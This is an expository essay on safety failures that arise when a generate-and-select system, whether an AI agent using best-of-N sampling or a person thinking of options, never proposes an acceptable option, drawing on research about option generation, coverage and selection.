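# Safety failures that come from never proposing the right option

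## Producing options first and choosing second

A generate-and-select system first produces a small number of possible answers or actions, then compares them and picks one. Many computer programs work this way, and so do people when they think of a few options and settle on one. The choice is limited to the options produced in the first step, so if none of them is safe, even a perfect comparison will lead to an unsafe choice.

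The simplest artificial version is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to the same question, a scoring model rates each one, and the system returns the highest-rated answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, count it among the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it. In a typical use, reported in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using computation equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model. A majority vote among the samples, or a second copy of the model that checks the work, can replace the scoring model.

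Agents, programs that take actions as well as write answers, often choose plans the same way. *Agentic Router* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates network equipment through typed commands. A language model writes five complete candidate commands, a smaller model predicts what each would do, and a formula ranks them by expected progress minus a penalty for risk. The top command goes to the device. In *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test for driving agents in a simulated city, the agent proposes up to four plans. The simulator runs each one to the end of the day and recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day.

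Coming up with options is so ordinary for people that decision research long overlooked it. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that most experiments give participants a set of buttons or objects to choose from. A traveller who has just missed a train has to think of the options unaided, such as going to the coffee bar or reading a newspaper. Kalis and colleagues define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. Under this definition, a feasible action that never comes to mind is not an option, but visiting a museum can be one for someone who does not know that the museum is closed.

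### The two factors

The generator is the part of a system, or of a person's thinking, that produces options, and the selector is the part that evaluates them and picks one. The options produced for one decision are its candidate set. An option is acceptable if it meets the stated standard of safety and adequacy for that decision. Coverage is whether the candidate set contains at least one acceptable option or, over many decisions, how often it does. A coverage failure is a decision with no acceptable option in the candidate set, and a selection failure is a decision where the set had an acceptable option but the selector didn't choose one.

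Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of decision systems that control communication networks, give the relation between these quantities:

Pr(acceptable outcome) = Pr(the set contains an acceptable option) × Pr(the selector picks an acceptable option, given that the set contains one)

To prove this, split all decisions into those where the set contains an acceptable option and those where it does not. In the second group, the chance of an acceptable outcome is zero because the pick comes from the set, so only the first group contributes. To make this exact, *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the selector must return one of the candidates unchanged. A selector that merges candidates or writes its own answer can succeed even when the set contains no acceptable option, but it is then doing part of the generator's work.

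In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had the small model GPT-5.4 nano make eight attempts at each of 500 software-engineering tasks. At least one attempt was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, and the selector chose a correct one on 76.4%, which gives a selection rate of about 97% (76.4/79.0). A perfect selector would have added 2.6 percentage points. It could not have helped with the other 21% of tasks, where all eight attempts were wrong.

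The selection rate depends on how well the selector distinguishes good options from bad ones, and also on which other options are in the pool. Ma and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question with the correct answer J and a pool of eight candidates. Three were unreadable, three answered A, one answered F and one answered J. A majority vote returned A, even though the pool contained the correct answer.

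The two factors are therefore not independent. A larger pool brings in more wrong answers as well as right ones, and the selector will choose some of the wrong ones. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Ma and colleagues' method raised coverage, but final accuracy with the original selector fell by 0.85 points.

A selector cannot improve the candidates while the pool stays fixed. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, state this as an inequality. On any single task, the chosen candidate can be no more correct than the best one in the pool, so accuracy averaged over tasks cannot exceed coverage. This holds for a selector of any strength and does not require independent samples. Sending the selector's criticisms back to the generator for another round can help, because the generator can then produce new candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa's system does this, and it recovered correct programs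 on some problems where every initial candidate was wrong.

Suppose each independent draw has a 2% chance of producing an acceptable option, and the system draws 20 times. The chance that all 20 miss is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so even a perfect selector succeeds only 33% of the time. A selector that recognizes the acceptable option nine times in ten succeeds 30% of the time. Imperfect selection therefore lowers the success rate by about three percentage points, while failure to produce an acceptable option lowers it by 67. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of at least one success in k draws, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one draw. The chance is lower when draws tend to fail together.

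All of these calculations depend on what counts as acceptable. Li and colleagues count a valid refusal or a request for clarification as an acceptable output whenever the task allows it. A network controller that rejects a request it cannot safely meet has therefore succeeded, even though no service started. Under this convention, if refusal is always on the list and the task permits it, coverage is complete by definition and every bad outcome is a selection failure. But if a patient needs treatment tonight and doing nothing would be harmful, the task does not permit refusal, so including it on the list does not improve coverage. Even when declining or asking for help is acceptable, a selector may not choose it. One engine in Li and colleagues' tests asked for help reliably on one task and hardly ever on another.

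### When an omission is a safety matter

Most coverage failures only reduce the quality of the result. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an operator asks for the detailed state of one neighbouring router. The candidate set contains an unsupported command and a coarse summary command, but not the detailed query. The operator gets an error message or a less useful table, and nothing in the network changes.

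Another of their examples has more at stake. One connection between routers needs a reset, but there is also a command that resets all of them at once, which can make parts of the network unreachable for a while. The ranking formula penalizes risky commands, so it would normally rank the blanket reset low. But if the set contained only variants of the blanket reset, the formula would still rank one of them first and the system would run it, because the penalty only lowers scores and doesn't let the system decline to act.

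Leaving out the right option is dangerous when the system must act, the remaining options do harm, and nobody notices what is missing. Designers often require the system to act for good reasons. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) screens five candidate movements for a robot, and if the screening model judges all five negative, the robot executes one anyway so that control never stalls. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same requirement as a defect in web agents, because an agent with no satisfactory candidate still has to commit to one, sometimes irreversibly. In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), by contrast, the planner discards every candidate it predicts to be unsafe and defers if none remain. A quarter of the test episodes contain no safe candidate, so deferring is the right response in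 those episodes.

The harm in the remaining options may not be obvious either. Madapathi's opening example is a database migration that is valid code and matches the user's request, but silently drops a rule that other services rely on to keep their records consistent. If every migration on the list does that, a reviewer who compares them for speed and clarity will still choose a harmful one.

The invisibility of the gap is the hardest of these conditions to remove. A log of the decision shows the candidates and their scores, so a missing option leaves no entry. Chen and colleagues note that even a visible failure is ambiguous, because a bad result from the top-ranked command does not show whether the set contained a better one. Researchers can find out afterwards by checking every candidate against the right answer, but a working system does not have that answer. Few designs seem to make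 any component responsible for noticing a missing option. In Li and colleagues' published coding of 139 lines of work on network control, 13 named an owner for the coverage check. When two language models recoded 129 of them, they agreed that 43 had such a check, compared with 11 in the published coding. The difference is so large that Li and colleagues do not estimate prevalence from these counts.

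Two other failures look much like an omission and call for different remedies. One is a selector that optimizes a faulty score. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics problems rises at first as N grows and then declines, while the scoring model's ratings stay high. The larger pool gives the scoring model more chances to meet a wrong answer that it overrates. An acceptable answer may well be sitting in the pool the whole time. Extra draws are the natural response to a rare option, and they make this problem worse, so a designer who confuses the two may spend computation on doing damage. (Huang and colleagues also use a "coverage coefficient", which grows as a good policy's answers become rarer under the model being sampled. A high coefficient therefore goes with low coverage.)

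A person who over-trusts a visible recommendation has alternatives in view, or could easily find them, but gives the recommendation more weight than it deserves. In a coverage failure, the reviewer may weigh everything on the screen correctly and still approve something harmful, because software upstream had cut the list down to one supposedly viable action. More scepticism helps with over-trust, but in a coverage failure it only helps the reviewer reject the action, and the reviewer then needs another source of options. The two problems can overlap. When a reviewer could have asked for more options but didn't because the recommendation looked sound, the failure is arguably both. The distinction matters little in control loops that run too fast for any human review.

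### Where an option can disappear

An acceptable option can fail to reach the selector because the generator cannot produce it, produces it too rarely, or withholds it, or because a filter removes it before selection.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues distinguish options a generator cannot produce from those it rarely produces. They call it a blind spot when the generator gives an option zero probability, since more draws will never produce it. An option with a small probability, as in the 2% example, will eventually appear given enough draws. A finite number of draws cannot tell these cases apart. When they doubled the attempts per task from eight to sixteen, coverage rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%, but they note that this plateau does not measure the blind spot, because an option with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly be missed too.

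A withheld option is one that the generator could propose but does not. For example, an employee might think of cancelling the launch but leave it off the slide, or a language model might give a certain answer under one prompt and never under another. Counting how often an option appears under the original conditions cannot distinguish withholding from inability. Better evidence of withholding is that the option appears when the prompt or incentive changes. People can also withhold an option without meaning to. Kalis and colleagues suggest that people may already evaluate options to some extent while forming them, so an unattractive possibility could drop out before the person has properly considered it.

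Filters are the most mundane cause and probably the easiest to check, since the discarded option existed and can be logged. The two-factor identity depends on the set of options the selector receives, so a filter counts as part of the generator. Shen and colleagues' web agent uses a language model to remove clearly unreasonable actions before any simulation. In *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026), several agents write programs to answer a question about a table of data, and an agent contributes no candidate if its program times out or breaks the required output format. Both rules save effort, but either can discard the only sound idea because it was unusual, slow or badly formatted.

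The losses from formatting alone may be large. When Ma and colleagues repaired incomplete and misformatted candidate answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, without changing the selector, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 19.2%. Some of that gain comes from newly generated content, because the repair step can ask the model to finish an incomplete answer.

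## How options come to a person's mind

People rarely search through everything they could do. Someone deciding what to cook could make thousands of dishes, but thinks of a handful and picks one. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) asked participants to list every option they had considered, even those they rejected at once. Participants typically listed between two and four.

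Morris and colleagues explain these short lists with two kinds of value. One is a stored average of how well an action has turned out in the past, such as "steak is good". Recalling it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't account for anything unusual about today. The other is an estimate that the person works out on the spot, for example that steak would be bad tonight because the guest is vegetarian. This is slower but more accurate. In Morris and colleagues' account, people use stored values to think of a few candidates, then use the slower evaluation to choose among them. Earlier theories usually treated the two kinds of value as competing for control of behaviour.

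### The stored-value model

The model starts with N possible actions, each with a stored value based on past experience and a value in the current situation. K of them come to mind, and an action's chance of coming to mind is proportional to its stored value. The person then evaluates those K actions in the current situation and chooses one with probability proportional to its current value. The correlation ρ between the two values across actions measures how well past experience predicts the present. At ρ = 1, the action that is usually best is also best now. At lower values of ρ, some usually good actions are poor choices now, and some usually poor actions are good ones.

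To find out how long the list should be, Morris and colleagues simulated agents with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. The simulation left out the element of chance, so each agent took the K actions with the highest stored values and then chose the best of them. Looking up stored values took no time, evaluating an action took 1 unit, and carrying one out took 25. An agent that evaluated all 1,000 actions found the best one but could act only once. An agent that relied on stored values alone could act 41 times, but with worse results. Considering five options took 30 units per decision, which allowed 34 decisions.

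When ρ was below 1, total reward was highest with sets of 2 to 12 options. At ρ = 1, evaluation added nothing, and acting on stored value alone earned the most. Considering every possible action never earned the most, although it came close when there were only 20 actions and each took a long time to carry out. Sets chosen at random earned much less than sets chosen by stored value.

This way of generating options works well on average. It misses some good choices in unusual situations but saves a great deal of effort. That tradeoff is reasonable for choosing dinner, which people do thousands of times and where a poor choice does little harm. The argument is weaker for safety, because the simulation adds up reward over many decisions and draws the values from a bell curve, so no single choice in it is ruinous. Morris and colleagues also say that they are not modelling choices a person makes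 once in a lifetime, such as where to go to college.

The simulated agents often miss the best action. When ρ is 0.5 and values are drawn as in the simulation, an agent that considers twelve of the 1,000 actions has the best one among them only about a quarter of the time. The agent still earns a good reward, because several other actions are nearly as good. If only the best action were acceptable, the same agent would have a coverage failure about three times in four.

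### Experiments on dinners and months

Testing the account requires a decision in which people's usual favourites are no longer good choices. Morris and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that contained seeds, needed much chewing or was moist. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that came to mind and rated each one twice, for how much they liked it in general and for how good it would be under the restrictions. Among the 185 people analysed, the two ratings were almost unrelated, so the researchers could separate their effects.

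Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking, and 49% were above it for value under the restrictions. General liking had a standardized effect of .47 on which dishes came to mind, compared with .16 for value under the restrictions. Of the dishes participants finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint for value under the restrictions, and general liking had no reliable effect on the choice. Participants took the restrictions into account when choosing, but the list they chose from depended more on what they generally liked.

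The method has some weaknesses. Nobody can list the dishes a participant didn't think of, so Morris and colleagues had to infer the chance of a dish coming to mind from the dishes participants did think of, using assumptions about the rest. People might also think of their favourites only because they eat them often. A follow-up with 105 people also measured frequency, and general liking remained the strongest predictor (.34, against .12 for frequency and .10 for value in context).

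Later experiments manipulated value directly. Each month was randomly assigned a value from 1 to 12 points, which participants learned over 132 choices between pairs of months. They were then asked to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and told that the earlier points no longer mattered. Months with high points still came to mind more often, but once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether the person chose it. In the first of these experiments, the fitted trend implies that the odds of coming to mind were about 40% higher for a 12-point month than for a 1-point month. The effect appeared in all three versions, but it was small, and in two of them it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

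Two further results complicate the account. Across these experiments, the worst months came to mind more often than middling ones, probably because extremes are memorable. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half were trained on months that all lost money, and stored value had no detectable effect in that half. So it is unclear how the mechanism works when a person has learned only which loss is smallest.

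In the last pair of experiments, Morris and colleagues asked some people for the best of a category and others for the worst. People asked to name the dinner they would least want sometimes thought of a dish they liked. The reverse, thinking of a disliked dish when asked for the dinner they would most want, was less than a sixth as likely. This gap could be partly because people know more dishes they like than dislike. The version with months avoids that problem, and its results went in the same direction, but they were significant in only one of two batches of data, and Morris and colleagues call them preliminary. The full series included nine experiments and 3,972 people.

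The account predicts that people will most often fail to think of the best action when it is one that is usually a poor choice. Many safety measures seem to be like this. Shutting down a plant, evacuating a building or turning a ship back would be an expensive mistake on almost any day, so experience gives it a low stored value. When it is the right action, the person in charge might never think of it alone, yet accept it at once if a colleague suggested it. Morris and colleagues did not test decisions like these. Drills may well help, since they give people experience in which the emergency action is the right one.

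People can also generate more options after evaluating the first few. Morris and colleagues expect that people often do this until one seems good enough. If so, a person would keep searching when the options are visibly bad, but would stop early at a harmful one that looks adequate.

### Value or memory

Other researchers put more weight on how memory search works than on stored value. In *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 2,811 people to choose from six categories, including fast-food chains, running shoes and salad dressings. Some participants saw a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others had to type an answer without one. A separate group of 256 people listed as many members of a category as they could, which showed how easily each item came to mind. McDonald's and other easily recalled items were chosen more often without a menu, while items that were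 harder to recall were chosen more often with one.

Zhang and colleagues then predicted the choices made without a menu from the other two sets of data:

P(choose i) ∝ Σₘ P(retrieve set m) × P(choose i from m)

For each set of items m that memory might produce, the formula multiplies the chance of retrieving that set by the chance of choosing item i from it, then adds the products. The first factor comes from a model in which recall moves from one item to an associated one. The second comes from the choices people made when given a menu. Zhang and colleagues did not fit the formula to the choices people made from memory, but its predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in them, averaged over the six categories. A model in which everyone could think of every option accounted for 69%, and one in which people took the first item they recalled accounted for 22%.

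These results show that people often fail to retrieve options they would have preferred. Whether value helps to determine what people retrieve remains unclear, because popular items were also easier to recall (the correlation ranged from .42 to .84). The months experiments are better evidence on this question, since the points were random and every month appeared equally often in training. But the effect was modest, and Morris and colleagues accept that memory search explains much of what comes to mind. For instance, some of their dental patients seem to have searched directly for foods that need little chewing.

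The two accounts are compatible, but they explain different omissions. If stored value dominates, people leave out actions that usually turn out badly. If association dominates, they leave out actions they rarely encounter or that nothing in the situation brings to mind, however good those actions are. A written list of options helps in both cases, but it can also hide the problem from researchers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clinical tests that supply the options may underestimate how much trouble patients with dementia have making everyday decisions.

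Retrieving options from memory does not seem to be enough for unfamiliar problems. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave 141 students six minutes each to propose solutions to a city's parking shortage, a charity's loss of funding and the waste of energy at home. The students also took tests of memory, attention, intelligence and verbal fluency, and an ideas test, in which they listed unusual uses for objects such as a brick. The ideas test explained 14 to 19% of the variation in how many options students produced, beyond what all the other measures explained. Tests of memory and general ability explained little. Knowledge and experience contributed noticeably only in the energy problem, the most familiar of the three. The comparison somewhat favours the ideas test, because listing uses for a brick is itself a task of generating options.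 Still, verbal fluency tests also involve producing long lists, and they predicted much less.

### Whether more options help

If good options come to mind first, a person might do best to stop looking for more early on. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed that experienced people facing a familiar kind of problem often choose the first option they think of. Their explanation is that practice strengthens the links in memory between situations and the options that suit them, so good options come to mind sooner.

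Johnson and Raab tested this with teenage handball players, as Bennis and Pachur (2011) describe in *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win*. The players watched a match video that froze after ten seconds, and named the first move that came to mind. They then had 45 seconds to think of more moves and pick the best. Four coaches from professional-level teams rated every option. The share of appropriate moves fell markedly after the first one. Players kept their first idea in about 60% of cases, but always keeping it would have led to better decisions than the ones they made with the extra time.

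The evidence from chess is less favourable. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, showed 34 tournament players four positions. Players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to decide. The first move was clearly better than the second and third only among the ten masters. The extra four minutes helped weaker players choose better moves but did not help the masters. The masters did not list fewer candidates than weaker players. They averaged 3.58 and the weakest group 2.75, although a difference of that size could be chance in so small a sample.

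Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with the same four positions and 92 players, who were weaker on average. The first move was not significantly better than later ones (p = .159), and players kept it in only 37.3% of cases. Players with higher ratings listed more moves, contrary to the prediction that expertise shortens the list. Raab and colleagues conclude that the first idea becomes reliable only at a high level of skill. They also conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their average expert ratings of 2.32 out of 5 for moves under time pressure and 2.93 for moves without it. Because both studies used the same four positions, they provide little evidence about chess in general.

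Much of the disagreement over whether it is better to think of few or many options comes from measuring different things. Del Missier and colleagues found that students who proposed more options tended to have a better best option in two of the three problems. The average quality of their other options tended to be lower, also in two of the three. The number of options had no significant direct correlation with the quality of the final choice in any of the problems.

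Coverage does not depend on the average quality of the options. Adding an option to a list cannot remove an acceptable one already there, so coverage can only rise or stay the same. But a longer list takes more time and makes selection harder, as it does with a language model's answers. The handball players who gave up a good first move for a worse one made a selection error. Their results are a reason to limit deliberation in fast play, but they are not evidence that a short list is more likely to contain an acceptable option.

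A few options are probably enough when a person has long experience of similar situations, has learned from the results, and faces a case that resembles the earlier ones. The case for stopping early is stronger still when time is short and a merely decent choice will do. Handball meets all these conditions, and chess seems to meet them only for masters. Del Missier and colleagues warn against a quick, narrow search when the choice has to be very good, there is time to think, and the best options are unfamiliar or hard to reach. Expertise gives limited protection when an unusual case looks like a routine one, because the expert's first idea will then be the right answer to the routine case. (How many good options people omit, even with ample time, is a separate question.)

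### Actions that seem impossible

People may never consider some actions because those actions do not seem possible. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. An action can therefore go unconsidered because it is improbable or because it is bad.

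*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports three studies in which adults often treated immoral and irrational events as impossible by default. According to TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants judged whether each of 144 things was possible. For example, someone who needs to get to the airport might take a taxi, levitate and fly there, hijack a car (immoral), or sell their own car in exchange for a ride (irrational). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had as long as they liked. The hurried participants were more likely to call the immoral actions impossible, and the effect was similar but weaker for irrational actions. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the effect for immoral actions, and reviewers had approved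 that study's plan before data collection.

Cushman defends the habit of ruling out immoral and irrational actions as practical. He told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people, unlike scientists and philosophers, are not trying to be perfectly accurate about what is possible. They want to spend their time on actions worth considering, and immoral or irrational ones seldom are. The habit also guards against mistakes in choosing, which are more likely under temptation or pressure, because a person cannot choose an action, such as a theft, that never came to mind.

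A person who cannot imagine wrongdoing will not prepare for it, and a security plan is worse if it ignores the possibility of a dishonest employee. Phillips thinks people avoid this problem by switching between two ways of thinking, one for their own conduct and that of people close to them, and another that allows for bad behaviour by others. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), he said it would be "a terrible idea" never to consider that something bad could happen to you. The studies of quick judgments do not show how reliably people make that switch when they need to.

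The other harm arises when an action that is nearly always a mistake is the best thing to do. Breaking a stranger's car window is usually wrong, but it is right when a child is trapped inside in the heat. Selling a car for a ride to the airport is foolish unless the flight is the last one out of a city under attack. Stored values handle such cases badly, whether the usual objection is moral or practical. The filter probably prevents more harm than it causes in ordinary life because these cases are rare, but none of these experiments measured how often they occur.

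Time to reflect made participants more willing to accept that immoral actions were possible, which suggests that a pause could correct the filter. But the experimenters had already named each action, so participants only had to judge it. Someone deciding alone has to think of the action first, and the experiments do not show that a pause would be enough for that.

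## How much people leave out, and why they do not notice

To measure what people leave out, researchers need a list of what those people could have proposed. Charles Gettys and his team at the University of Oklahoma compiled one from other people's ideas. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reviews six years of this work. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues later published the research on actions in a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987).

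The team's main task concerned a real problem, the shortage of parking at the university. Students imagined they were representatives to the parking committee and wrote down every action that came to mind, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers and sorted them into a tree so that minor variations on one idea did not count as separate ideas. The limbs were broad approaches, such as building new facilities, and the branches were particular versions of them, such as a high-rise car park. A second group of people judged which actions were feasible, and a third rated the utility of the feasible ones.

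To score one person, the researchers ranked that person's actions from best to worst and kept a running total of their utilities. They did the same for the whole tree and compared the two totals at each step. A person who had thought of every high-value action would match the tree, while someone who had only thought of ten places to build a car park would fall far short.

The tree is a lower bound on the possible actions, because it contains only those that somebody in the sample wrote down. More participants would have added more actions. If no student thought of an idea, it is missing from the tree, and omitting it lowers nobody's score. Some statistical methods try to estimate from the sample how much is missing. Gettys answers the opposite worry, that the tree sets an unfairly high standard, by pointing out that the best participant came close to matching it. That is a fair reply, but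 the best participant's ideas were also part of the pool, so the comparison cannot show what everyone missed.

The typical student listed about 11 actions. Two or three were good, meaning they had a utility above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The tree contained at least 25 actions that good. The cutoff was arbitrary, but Gettys reports that other cutoffs lead to similar conclusions.

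Only about 7% of students named the top-rated action, improving the local trolley and bus services. About two thirds named the second-best, a high-rise car park, which was getting a lot of publicity in the student newspaper. The publicity probably explains much of that difference. Quality can't explain it, since the idea that fewer students named had the higher rating.

An incomplete list is not always a coverage failure. If any action above 45 points would do, the typical student had two or three acceptable options and could have made a decent choice. Gettys objects that a committee choosing from 25 good actions would do better than one choosing from three. Omissions become a safety problem when fewer actions are acceptable. Suppose only one of those 25 actions were acceptable, and a student's list was equally likely to include any of them. A list with 2.5 good actions would then have a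 10% chance of including the acceptable one. If the acceptable action were the trolley improvement, the chance would be 7%.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the omissions. In a follow-up, the researchers offered one group up to a dollar per action, depending on its quality, another group 50 cents per action regardless of quality, and a third group no bonus. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better than the others, but neither paid group differed significantly from the unpaid one. Students again produced only two or three good actions each. The results changed little whether students or parking experts rated the utilities, or whether the researchers built the tree by hand or with a statistical clustering program.

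### Why the list feels complete

Afterward, the students in the payment study estimated how many good actions they had failed to think of. A few saw that the possibilities were almost endless. Most gave a number, and the median in each group was between 2.5 and 3. The tree suggests that the real figure was above 20. The students may have defined a good action differently from the researchers, but only a very large difference in definition would explain that gap. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, because the person who has it feels nothing wrong.

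His explanation is that people use the same memory search to list options and to estimate how many they have missed. If few more come to mind, they conclude that few remain. The people who are worst at retrieving options therefore get the least warning that their lists are incomplete. In Gettys' phrase, people feel "fat and happy" about their lists when they ought to feel "thin and worried".

This explanation assumes that people could have produced more options, and another of the team's experiments shows that they could. Students worked on the parking problem until they said they could think of nothing else. The researchers then gave some of them general strategies, in effect asking for ways to get more parking without building more spaces. Others received specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. Students given strategies added an average of 3.4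 branches to the 8.2 they already had, while those given examples added only 1.3 to their 7.2, mostly small variations on the examples.

Without help, only about one student in ten had thought of painting the parking lines closer together. Everyone has squeezed one more book onto a full shelf, so the principle was hardly new to them, but they seem to have stored it as a solution to other problems and not connected it with parking. Coming back to the problem a week later did not help much, as students mostly produced new variations on their earlier ideas.

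Gettys' team also tested this account more directly by asking people to judge how likely certain explanations of some facts were to be correct. People were overconfident in the explanations they were given, but became less so when the researchers asked them to name others or had a computer display some. Both steps made the missing explanations easier to think of without adding any evidence about which explanation was true.

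Even a category labelled "other" does not protect people from this mistake. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with a branch for each main cause, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a last branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a diagram without three of the main branches, so they should have counted those failures under "all other problems". Judging by the estimates from people who saw the full diagram, that category's share should have risen from about 8% to about 47%. It rose only to 14%, which means that people's estimates left out most of the failures from the missing branches.

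Fischhoff and colleagues gave an explanation close to Gettys', that people do not think of causes they are not shown. Others have disputed this. Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued that the categories are vague, so when a branch is removed, people may reasonably assign its faults to a related branch that remains. On that view, some of the causes that seem forgotten have been counted under another branch. Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed that people start by dividing the probability evenly among the branches they see, then adjust too little. This could produce a similar error even in someone who remembered every missing cause.

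More than one of these explanations may be right, and they call for different remedies. If the problem is memory, people should list what belongs in "other" before judging its probability, and the Oklahoma result suggests that this helps. If people are dividing probability evenly among the categories, the way an analyst splits them also matters, and a reminder to think harder would not be enough. Either way, a reviewer who sees a tidy list with a low probability for "other" will tend to accept that probability.

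### Experts and groups

In the first results that Gettys reports, experts did little better than non-experts at listing possibilities. Car mechanics diagnosing a fault listed about as many possible causes as people who were not mechanics, and both groups believed their lists were more complete than they were. In another task, university curriculum advisers and students saw the courses someone had taken and listed that person's possible majors. The chance that a list contained the true major was about 51% for the advisers and 48% for the students.

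Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 graduate students in psychology how their own department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. These participants knew the subject very well and had a personal interest in the answer. They averaged about 33 actions each, including a couple that they added during the following week, and their lists were much more complete than those of undergraduates in the earlier studies. Part of the difference may come from how completeness was measured. Each list was compared with a pool of ideas from just those 12 people, and any one person contributes a larger share of a smaller pool.

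To test whether expertise was the cause, Engelmann and Gettys asked the same graduate students and twelve undergraduates how a penniless Canadian student, barred from working in the United States, could find a way to live. The graduates had no special knowledge of this problem. This time the answers were scored against a tree from an earlier study, so the size of the pool could not favour the graduates. The graduates still covered more of the six broad approaches, averaging 5.0 against 3.2 for the undergraduates.

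The graduates also scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, the same kind of test that best predicted the number of options in Del Missier and colleagues' study. Engelmann and Gettys conclude that divergent thinking, a general talent for producing varied ideas, explains the graduates' lists better than expertise does. The evidence is only suggestive, because the correlations between test scores and performance, which ranged from .43 to .49, were calculated across both groups combined. Any other difference between graduates and undergraduates could have contributed to them. The first experiment also had no comparison group of people who were equally inventive but knew nothing about the department. Engelmann and Gettys say that the effect of expertise remains unsettled and that a future study should match experts and non-experts on divergent thinking.

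When asked how many reasonable actions remained, the graduates in the second experiment gave a median of 4 and the undergraduates a median of 5, even though the graduates had found far more of what was in the tree. With only 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that feeling nearly finished is a poor guide to how complete a list is.

Several people can cover more possibilities than one, provided they work separately. In another study using the task about majors, one person's list had a 34% chance of containing the true answer. Four people who discussed the problem and made a joint list reached 43%, while the merged lists of four people who had worked alone reached 54%. Gettys found the same pattern with parking, where pairs who talked did not do significantly better than one person. Even when pairs exchanged ideas only by computer, much of what they added was minor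 elaboration of each other's suggestions.

Merging lists that people wrote separately can catch a rare idea. If 7% of people think of an action, the merged lists of ten people have a 52% chance of including it, and it takes about 32 people to reach 90%. These figures assume that people's omissions are unrelated. Colleagues with the same training and news sources will do worse because they tend to miss the same ideas, and merging their lists can't recover an idea that none of them had.

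### Forgotten objectives

People also leave out some of what they want from a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a major decision, such as choosing a school. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of those they had already written down. In all three studies, they had left out about half of the objectives they ticked.

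Students in the third study had the best chance to be thorough. They were choosing a summer internship at the time and had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through. They still listed, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the objectives they had forgotten almost as important as the ones they had remembered, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale.

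One objection is that a master list may create objectives as well as recall them, since it is easy to tick anything that sounds sensible. Bond and colleagues reply that people would not go on to rate such items as highly important. They also slipped a made-up objective into the rating stage, and students rated it only 2.9. This shows that students were paying attention when they rated, but it is weaker evidence that they ticked carefully, because the made-up objective was not on the master list.

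Ralph Keeney, one of the researchers, found a similar pattern in a business. He interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software about what the new company should achieve, then let each of them revise a written list. The average executive mentioned 36% of the 39 specific objectives in the combined list. The group later agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, but that does not prove that each executive personally cared about every item, so the 36% figure may exaggerate how much each one forgot.

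Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students who had just seen how many of their own objectives they had forgotten why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said their thinking had been too narrow, and just over a third said it had been too shallow. The researchers also sorted the objectives from the earlier data into categories. People had remembered a large share of the objectives in their best category and very few in their worst. Some of that gap would appear by chance, because the researchers ranked each person's categories by how many objectives the person had remembered.

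They then tested ways to help, and some of the most natural ones failed. People who started with four sample objectives missed 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for people who got no help. People given category headings at the start wrote longer lists but missed just as many objectives. Headings worked better on a second attempt. Doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed an average of 7.25 objectives, then added an average of 4.5 more when they went back over the problem category by category.

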